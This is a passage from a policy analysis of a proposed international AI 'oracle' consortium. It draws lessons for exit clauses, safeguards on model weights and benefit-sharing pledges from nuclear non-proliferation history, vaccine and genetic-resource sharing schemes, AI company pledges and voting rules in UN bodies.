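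North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, after inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In October 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. In late December North Korea cut the seals on its reactor, fuel pond and separation plant, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* describes, and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once. In its statement, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, it argued that it had only suspended the 1993 notice, so nearly all of the required three months had already passed.

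Neither the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Security Council ever issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. In April 2003 the Council only expressed "concern". North Korea's inspection agreement lasted only as long as its membership of the treaty, so the country also claimed to be free of inspections at plants it had built as a member.

When North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it kept the reactor, the separation plant and about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. It still had to extract the plutonium and build a device that would explode. It tested one on 9 October 2006, 45 months after withdrawing, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. The International Peace Institute (2010) noted that no other state had declared its withdrawal from the treaty, and none has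 done so since.

In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back from a state that leaves. A supplier can at least try to recover a reactor or a drum of uranium, but a consortium could not take back the answers a departing member had already received.

### Britain after the McMahon Act

British scientists joined the American bomb project under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. About two dozen worked at Los Alamos, among them the physicist William Penney. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation after the war, but they kept both agreements secret from Congress. In 1946 Congress passed Senator McMahon's Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, and President Truman signed it on 1 August. It prohibited sharing information about atomic weapons with any other country. McMahon reportedly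 told Churchill later that he would not have proposed it if he had known of the Quebec Agreement.

The returning scientists knew how the plutonium bomb worked because they had helped to design it. But the Americans had largely kept them away from the reactors that made the plutonium. After ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, Britain had to design and build its own reactors, a chemical separation plant and a weapons factory. It tested a bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952, six years and two months after Truman signed the act.

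Dividing the work into compartments had given the United States some protection, since making the plutonium took up much of the time Britain needed to build its bomb. Excluding Britain did not stop it from becoming a nuclear power, though it might have built a bomb even with American cooperation. The United States resumed cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The partnership had ended because the president's promise of access did not bind Congress, which had never heard of it. Members of an oracle consortium could lose access in the same way.

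### Khan and Urenco

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together. Their consortium, Urenco, used centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate uranium-235, which is needed for reactors and bombs, from heavier uranium. In 1972 a Dutch subcontractor hired A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe. In late 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, he spent 16 days at Urenco's Dutch plant helping to translate secret German designs. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and the names of companies that made the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

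Pakistan still had to build a laboratory, buy special steel and electronics abroad, and get thousands of centrifuges to work. It also needed a bomb design, which American officials believe came from China. It probably had enough enriched uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s, roughly a decade after Khan's return. It waited until May 1998 to test, days after India tested again, so the test date is a poor measure of how long the work took.

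Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco's three owners had all remained in the consortium, so no exit clause could have prevented this. MacAskill's project would face the same risk, because it would contract out its technical work to AI companies, whose engineers could leave with what they knew.

### Breakout time in Iran

In arms control, breakout time is the time a state would need, once it decided to act, to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Analysts often count about 25 kilograms as enough. Breakout time excludes the time needed to build the bomb.

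The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, a small stockpile and about a third of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that this lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and reached 60 per cent enrichment in 2021. In 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

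It fell so far because the early stages of enrichment take most of the effort, which engineers measure in separative work units. By the standard formula, making a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 units from natural uranium, if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, but only about 2.2 units from 60 per cent uranium, if the waste contains 20 per cent. A state with 60 per cent uranium has therefore done about 99 per cent of the work. On the same assumptions, a bomb containing 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium would take about 44 kilograms of Iran's 60 per cent material. Iran's last verified stock, 440.9 kilograms, was enough for ten bombs, as the IAEA also estimates.

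Estimates for 2026 measure something slightly different, the time needed to make the material and build a bomb. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, American intelligence estimated this would take three to six months. Afterwards the estimate was nine months to a year, and two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change it.

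Both estimates are uncertain because inspectors no longer know where the uranium is. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the uranium. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran declared in June 2025.

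Iran has done this without leaving the NPT. Lawmakers introduced a bill to withdraw in the spring, arguing that membership had not protected the country from attack. But Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes the foreign ministry as saying that nobody has informed it of a decision to leave. A safeguard that depends on formal notice of withdrawal would therefore not have taken effect. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. A member of an oracle consortium might refuse inspectors if it thought their reports would help an enemy find its data centres.

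### Answers, methods and weights

A state leaving an oracle consortium could take with it answers, methods for building such a system, and the model weights. Each would give it a different breakout time.

How long an answer stays useful depends on its subject: a harvest forecast is worthless after the harvest, but a recipe for a new material remains useful for decades. A member that expected to leave would ask for what it would need on its own, including how to build an oracle. It could get most of the way to building one without breaking a rule, just as a state that has enriched uranium to 60 per cent has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb.

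Trained staff take methods with them when they leave, as Penney and his colleagues did. A state that has the methods still needs chips. Suppose that training a comparable system takes 10^27 operations, MacAskill's threshold for approval, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100. Training would then take about 29 million chip-days.

| Chips available | Training time | Training time if better methods cut the work to a ninth |
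|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 10.6 months |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 32 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 3 days |

The last column assumes two years of progress at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite. A superintelligent system might need far more computing, so these times only illustrate the effect of the number of chips. They also leave out the time needed to collect data, fix mistakes and test the result.

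A state that took the weights would not have to train the model. Khan's drawings described a centrifuge that Pakistan had to build thousands of times, but weights are a finished product. Many of today's large models can run on a single rack of chips. If a host state seized a working data centre, it would have both the weights and the chips, and could ask its own questions the same day.

### Which safeguard covers which loss

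The proposed safeguards mostly protect the weights.

| Safeguard | Answers already read | Methods | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, encrypted weights | None | None | Protects stored copies but not running ones |
| Shared kill switches | None | Only if the switches are in the chips used for training | Stops known machines but not hidden copies |
| Dispersed data centres | None | None | Leaves the others a working system, but adds places to steal it from |
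| Notice period | None | Time to arrange monitoring | Time to remove machines, if the state cooperates |
| Loss of access | None, but stops new answers | None | None against a state with a copy |
| Removal of chips | None | Prevents large training runs | Prevents use while no chips remain |
| Monitoring of former staff | None | May reveal a secret project | None |

If a member keeps its access during 12 months' notice, it can spend the year asking questions to prepare for independence. If access ends on the day it gives notice, it will ask those questions before giving notice.

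The threat of losing access might keep a small member in the consortium if it depends on the oracle for medicine or economic advice. The same threat would not deter a host that has its own copy.

Scher and colleagues propose interviewing people who have worked on restricted AI research and monitoring where they work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so watching many of them may be feasible. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Such measures might catch another Khan, but they would do little about a government that openly hired its returning engineers and forbade them to give interviews.

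None of the safeguards in the table can take back an answer once a member has left with it. Refusing the most dangerous questions or sharing the answers with every member would help, but only if the consortium did so before anyone left.

### Exit clauses in AI treaty drafts

MIRI's draft agreement has the stricter exit clause of the two detailed drafts. It keeps the usual language about supreme interests but requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. It must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Even after it leaves, other states may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, if they have credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.

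The clause would make a departing member surrender the chips it needs to use the methods and weights it keeps. But a state determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips before leaving, and could expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in December 2002. The other members would then have to rely on force. They might use it against a small state, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war.

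Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and they list stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them. The switches would be the most direct check on a superpower but also the most dangerous, because in a crisis each government might fear that the other was about to disable its AI, and so have a reason to act first.

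MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that may leave must give at least 12 months' notice. That would hardly restrain a government that had decided to go. Under the draft, the project owns its models and intellectual property, so the other members would have a legal claim to whatever a departing state took. The draft doesn't provide for what happens to that state's equity, its staff or the data centres on its territory. The split weights and kill switches are meant to guard against a departing state taking the models, but no article specifies when founders may use them against a member that leaves.

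The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, lets a party leave about three months after giving notice, without imposing any duties about chips or models. That is reasonable for a treaty about human rights and the rule of law, because its members don't share a machine.

A harsh exit clause may discourage states from joining, and an easy one lets them use the consortium and then leave. MacAskill does not address exit terms. Leaving them out may help negotiators agree quickly, but it postpones the argument over them until one government already has a reason to leave.

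### When the strongest member leaves

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after giving a year's notice and paying what it owed. It left on 22 January 2026 with about $260 million in dues unpaid, and the WHO had no means of collecting them.

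The United States had supplied roughly a sixth of the WHO's money, and cuts in aid from other governments added to the shortfall. The organization cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, halved its senior management and planned to shed more than a fifth of its staff. Its members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent. A network of more than 700 laboratories that test for measles and rubella had depended entirely on American money, and in March 2025 the WHO warned that the network might have to close.

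In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more organizations and treaties, including the UN climate convention. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026. UNESCO was better prepared for this than the WHO. In 2011 the United States had stopped paying its dues, which were then 22 per cent of the regular budget, and UNESCO had since found other donors. By 2025 American money made up about 8 per cent of its total budget.

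These departures also make it easier for other countries to leave. In the Tehran Times article *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, a spokesman for the parliament's security committee cites more than 60 American withdrawals and asks why an Iranian one should surprise anyone.

If a member that pays a share s of the budget leaves, the others must multiply their payments by 1/(1 − s) to keep the budget the same. This factor is 1.2 for the WHO, where s is about a sixth, and almost 2.1 for MacAskill's project, where the United States would provide 52 per cent. The strongest member can therefore demand concessions by threatening to leave, as long as the others think it could manage alone.

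The WHO kept its offices, records and expertise when the United States left, but an oracle consortium could lose the machine. MacAskill would put half of the data centres in other founding countries, so the remaining members could continue with half of the computing power if enough founders agreed to unlock the weights. If the rule still counted nine founders after the United States left, six of the other eight would have to consent. Any three could then prevent the rest from restarting the system, and the United States could try to persuade three of them to do so. The treaty should therefore settle in advance how many founders must consent after a withdrawal.

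## Vaccines, nuclear fuel and genetic resources: whether promises to share benefits are kept

Countries outside an oracle consortium, and members too weak to bargain for much, would have to rely on its promises to share the benefits. Governments and companies have made similar promises about nuclear power, vaccines and genetic data, which can be compared with what they delivered.

### Nuclear technology and a reserve of fuel

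Most parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed not to build nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. The article sets no amounts, prices or deadlines, so a supplier can refuse almost any particular sale without clearly breaking it.

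In Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries with nuclear weapons promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, and to charge nothing for the research behind them. The idea proved impractical and nobody received anything. The drafters had guessed wrong about which benefits the technology would bring, and people drafting a pledge about a superintelligent oracle could easily make the same mistake.

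The ordinary help promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did arrive. The IAEA spends roughly €100 million a year on technical cooperation, including cancer treatment and crop research, and exporters have sold many power reactors. Exporters have been much less willing to share the technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which urges restraint in selling both technologies. Many developing countries complained that the suppliers were changing the treaty's terms. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty, from its usual conditions for civilian nuclear trade. This gave India access that the treaty had offered to countries in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

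The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is based on a narrower promise, to sell reactor fuel to a country whose suppliers have cut it off. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation* reports that governments and other donors gave $150 million, enough to build the bank and run it for 20 years. Jawerth explains in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that the IAEA owns the uranium. According to Вологодская (2026) in *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, the bank's 90 tonnes would fill one standard 1,000-megawatt reactor once. The bank could therefore help one country through a dispute but could not replace a major exporter.

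The IAEA's director general decides whether a request for fuel meets criteria that the agency's board approved in advance. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the supply to a power plant, and the country must be unable to buy fuel elsewhere. The country must also have a full inspection agreement and be complying with it. The Arms Control Association (2015) described a further requirement, that the agency should not need the consent of the state that supplied the uranium. Otherwise the government that caused a shortage might be able to block the replacement fuel.

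Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA also negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China. Either could still stop a train in a crisis. The agency has not announced any withdrawal of uranium from the bank. The bank can be useful as insurance even if no country draws on it, but nobody yet knows how it would perform in a dispute between powerful states.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The WHO and two vaccine organizations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries. They aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. COVAX shipped its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, so it had met less than half of its target by the deadline. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion.

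Rich governments ordered vaccines in mid-2020, before the trials finished, and could pay at once. COVAX had to raise money first. By the end of 2020 it had about $2.4 billion for poorer countries, but manufacturers had already sold much of their early output. COVAX also depended heavily on one company, the Serum Institute of India, which stopped exporting in March 2021 when infections surged in India.

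Donations made up part of the shortfall, but many doses arrived close to their expiry dates. According to UNICEF, poorer countries refused more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mainly for this reason. COVAX still saved many lives, at least 2.7 million by Gavi's estimate. But a dose that arrived in 2023 did much less good than one in early 2021, when few people had any immunity. An oracle's answer can lose its value in the same way if the holder shares it only after using it.

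### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Poor countries sometimes have something that rich ones need. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led to the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, under which vaccine makers that want virus samples from the WHO's laboratory network sign contracts in advance. They typically promise to give the WHO about a tenth of their pandemic vaccine, or to reserve that share at an affordable price, as the vaccine leaves the factory.

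Companies that use the network also owe a combined total of about $28 million a year, and have paid well over $200 million since 2012. They pay because they need the viruses and the WHO knows who they are. The vaccine contracts are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since they began. They bind companies but not governments, which could seize the doses or forbid their export. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, before the framework existed, the United States promised a tenth of its vaccine to poorer countries, then postponed the donation when supplies ran short at home.

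The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, extends the idea to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production of pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it free. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing samples and benefits, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

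The main dispute is whether researchers and companies should be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Developed countries want this, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries fear that they would then share their data with no guarantee of vaccines in return. Negotiators also disagree about which laboratories and databases should take part, and whether the annex should leave out influenza, which already has its own framework (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

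Anonymous downloads let a scientist start work on a vaccine within minutes. But the WHO cannot hold a company to a contract if it doesn't know that the company used the data. An oracle's operator would know who had asked each question, although it might not know who else the asker shared the answer with.

### The nearly empty Cali Fund

The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, applies a similar exchange to plants, animals and microbes. A company that wants a physical sample needs the source country's permission and an agreement on sharing any benefits. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* describes a gap in these rules. Once a sample's genetic sequence is online, a company can use the sequence without touching the organism. The main databases record 34 million downloads a year, and only 16 per cent of their sequences include a country of origin.

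In 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to create the Cali Fund, which would collect money from whole industries instead of tracing each genetic sequence. According to the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), a company should pay 1 per cent of its profit or 0.1 per cent of its revenue if it exceeds two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Half of the money would go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

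The Cali Fund's supporters expected about $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000, plus $7 in interest, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026). When governments met in Armenia in October 2026, three small companies had paid $7,085, and pledges totalled $10,656 (UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*). By 10 November five companies had paid $10,588, nearly all of the pledged money. But governments had designed the fund to rely on payments that large companies never promised to make.

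UA.News cites an estimate that the 15 largest drug companies could have paid $756 million on their 2025 results. One per cent of their combined profit of about $161 billion would be $1.6 billion, so the estimate presumably assumes that companies can choose the cheaper rate. None of them has paid. Their trade federation argues that the fund overlaps with existing laws and ignores that some medicines use no genetic data. Companies also want a certificate confirming that one payment settles their obligations everywhere, which the fund cannot yet provide.

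These complaints are reasonable, but the companies also lose little by waiting. Payment is voluntary, and few countries offer an incentive, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The United States, where many of the largest users are based, has never ratified the convention. Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports that the meeting in Armenia confirmed the recommended rates but left other rules for 2028. A draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would let the fund start distributing money before 2028 if it reached $150 million, about 14,000 times what it had.

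### When a holder keeps its promise

A simple condition explains much of this record. A holder keeps its pledge while the gain from withholding the benefit is no greater than the expected cost in sanctions, reputation and lost cooperation. If G is the gain, p is the chance that others notice and respond, and S, R and C are the three costs, the holder keeps its pledge while

G ≤ p(S + R + C).

Suppose a government gains 40 by withholding a benefit, the three costs are 20, 15 and 25, and p is 80 per cent. The expected cost of withholding is 48, more than the gain, so the government shares. If an emergency raises the gain to 60, it stops sharing.

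A superintelligent adviser could both raise the gain from breaking a promise to share and lower the cost. Exclusive access to its answers might give a government new weapons or control of whole industries. The adviser could also help the government replace imports, evade sanctions, hide what it had withheld and persuade the public that it had done nothing wrong. A government that expected to need no partners would care less about losing them. If the gain in the example tripled to 120, the costs halved to 30 and p fell to 50 per cent, the expected cost would be 15, an eighth of the gain.

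Outsiders could put more trust in a government's pledge to share medical answers than in a pledge to share everything. Copying an answer costs almost nothing, and a government that shares a malaria cure can still treat its own citizens, losing at most some export income. But a method of breaking codes is valuable largely because rivals don't have it.

In 2021 the governments of countries that made vaccines had to choose between sharing them and keeping them at home. India exported more than 60 million doses early in the year, when it had few infections, and stopped in March when cases rose sharply. It resumed deliveries to COVAX in November, after the wave had passed and its factories were making more. India's policy changed as the benefit of keeping doses at home rose and fell. Other countries criticized the halt but imposed no sanctions, partly because they were keeping vaccines for themselves.

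The United States had contracts that gave it first claim on doses made in the country. It also held millions of AstraZeneca doses that its regulator had not authorized. In March it lent about four million of these to Mexico and Canada, and in April, with plenty of other vaccines available, it said it would share up to 60 million. The early stockpile fits the condition less well because Americans could not yet use the doses, but they were insurance against a shortage and the government gave up little by keeping them.

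The European Union began requiring permission for vaccine exports in January 2021, after AstraZeneca delivered less than expected. Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia in March, but the EU approved almost every other request. The EU's own vaccine production relied on foreign suppliers. For example, a British factory made an ingredient for the Pfizer vaccine produced in Belgium, and Britain could have withheld it if the EU had banned exports to Britain.

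The condition fits these decisions fairly well, but nobody measured beforehand what governments stood to gain or lose. That makes it easy to say afterwards that a government which withheld vaccines must have had more to gain. India is the best evidence because the same government changed its policy twice as its situation changed. The condition also assumes that a government acts as one body and weighs gains and losses carefully, but ministers may keep a promise out of conviction or break one in a panic.

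### Pledges by AI companies

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, measured as a share of the world's total economic output. In its illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on profit between 1 and 10 per cent of output, and 50 per cent on profit above that.

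If world output were $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion. It would owe about $251 billion in total, or about a tenth of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the promise to be a binding contract. They argued that companies might agree because such profits were unlikely, so signing would cost little at the time and earn goodwill. But the company would owe most when it was rich and powerful enough to resist a court, and it could reduce what it owed by reinvesting its profits. A company that used a superintelligent oracle for its own purposes instead of selling answers might show little profit at all. No leading developer has announced signing such a clause.

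In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The Charter created no outside body to enforce these promises. In 2019 OpenAI limited its investors' returns, to 100 times their money in the first round, and promised to give anything above the limits to its nonprofit parent.

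The restructuring of October 2025 removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26 per cent. OpenAI said that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Altman added that capped profits had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were several strong competitors.

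The change helps the foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and hurts it if the company becomes enormously valuable. Suppose investors and employees could have received $1 trillion in total under the limits.

| Value to distribute | Nonprofit's part with the limits | Foundation's part at 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
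| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Above about $1.35 trillion, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit more. The foundation also received a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Those shares would narrow the difference, while new share sales would widen it. The limits were meant for the case in which they would have been worth most, and OpenAI removed them before they could apply.

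OpenAI had first planned to take control away from the nonprofit as well, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states and could have gone to court. Nonprofit control was the part of the promise that survived, and the attorneys general had the power to defend it from outside the company.

Anthropic's pledge concerned safety rather than sharing benefits, but keeping it would also have put the company at the greatest disadvantage when competition was strongest. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company committed to pausing development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed this commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one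 developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that one company could not achieve some safeguards alone, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

That argument may be right, and Anthropic made the change openly. But when a rival makes progress, a company has more to gain from breaking almost any promise that is hard to keep, and each company in a race can cite the others as its reason. If the company can rewrite the promise without anyone else's agreement, the promise will probably last only until it becomes hard to keep.

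### Which safeguards could work for answers

Governments that signed vaccine contracts in 2020 did better than those that waited for COVAX to raise money. An oracle consortium could likewise sign contracts with outsiders before it had a working system. Because nobody can specify an answer in advance, a contract could reserve computing time instead. If health agencies in poorer countries received 5 per cent of the hours each week, they could ask about a new disease while the answer still mattered, which would be much more useful than a share at the end of the year. The contract would need to bind the host government as well as the operator, or the host could stop deliveries, as India did with vaccines.

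The fuel bank is a model for placing goods with a third party before a dispute begins. This works for uranium because the IAEA can store it for years and release it once. The consortium could similarly deposit finished answers with an independent body until their release date, but not answers to questions nobody has asked yet. For those, the third party would need a working copy of the oracle and the chips to run it, and would then hold the same power the consortium was trying to control.

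Automatic sharing works best when the benefit is money. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a UN body issued credits to projects that reduced emissions in developing countries and kept 2 per cent of the credits for the Adaptation Fund, which sold them for about $200 million. This income did not depend on companies choosing to give, as the Cali Fund's does, but it shrank when the price of credits collapsed. The equity that MacAskill would reserve for countries in good standing is also automatic, but it would give them money rather than answers. The closest equivalent for answers is a rule that every result in certain subjects, such as crop diseases, must be published as soon as the oracle produces it.

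Mutual dependence protected the vaccine trade between Britain and the EU, and Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples won poorer countries better terms. Countries that supply an oracle's chips, electricity or medical data would have similar leverage, but only until the oracle's holder no longer needed those supplies. They should therefore insist on receiving their share from the first day the oracle operates, rather than accept a promise of a larger share later.

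## The UN, the Global Fund and the seabed authority: seats for poorer countries and non-members

A country that doubts a promise to share benefits can ask for a seat on the body that makes the decisions. Few countries have much say over today's AI. The UN has started to give the others a chance to speak, but not to decide. In the Global Fund and the seabed authority, poorer countries have votes, under rules that an oracle consortium could copy.

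### The 118 countries

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. Only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all of them, and no other country could have, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The report's count left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which were open to almost every country, so the 118 countries were missing from rich countries' initiatives but not necessarily from every discussion of AI.

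The UN's trade and development agency repeated the number in 2025, and the UN's scientific panel on AI took it from the agency in 2026. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) said more loosely that over 100 countries had no meaningful voice, although India and the African Union had helped to shape that year's summit in Paris.

Attendance has improved since then. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

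### What the UN's new bodies can do

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the scientific panel in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Eight come from African countries, and no country has more than two. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks the panel for one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. It also limits the panel to non-military matters, so members could not assess how an oracle's answers might help an army.

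The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its first assessment that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. Governments need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late. The panel, which has no right to demand more information from developers, also found that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

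The Dialogue brought governments, companies and researchers together in Geneva for two days. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will submit its next annual report to a second meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying before the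 summit, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to complete the work.

None of these arrangements lets the UN enter a laboratory, test a model before its release or stop a company from training one. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues that the UN deals only with the effects of AI and is absent from the places where companies make it. Britain and the United States already test leading models under voluntary agreements. Accascina proposes a small UN unit that would test models on behalf of the other 191 member states, and thinks companies would cooperate to win trust in those countries. They might, but a company could leave a voluntary arrangement as soon as the unit found something embarrassing. Testing a model also would not give those states any right to use it.

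### One state, one vote

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. Decisions on important questions need the support of two thirds of the members voting, and no member has a veto. If every member voted, the 129 least populous could pass such a resolution while representing only about 8 per cent of the world's people.

The United States opposed the appointment of the scientific panel in February 2026 but could not block it under this rule. The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The panel could start work despite US opposition because it needed experts and a modest budget and did not depend on American chips.

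Most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, but its decisions on the UN budget bind members, and the large contributors gained influence over those decisions without getting more votes. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law to cut American payments unless votes on the budget became proportional to contributions. The Assembly kept equal votes, but in December 1986 it agreed that a committee which included the main contributors should settle the size of the budget by consensus. Poorer countries still had a majority of the votes but mostly stopped using it on the budget. An oracle consortium with equal votes could expect similar pressure from whichever member owned the data centres.

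### Equal blocs at the Global Fund

The Global Fund pays for the prevention and treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its board has 20 voting members in two blocs of ten. One bloc has eight donor governments, a company representative and a representative of private foundations. The other has seven developing countries and three representatives of charities and of people affected by the diseases. If the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of each bloc, or seven votes out of ten, so any four members of either bloc can block it.

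The United States has given about a third of the Global Fund's money but needs three other donors to block a decision, and four developing countries can also block one. The voting rule can also produce deadlock. In November 2006 the board failed to agree on a new executive director and had to restart the search.

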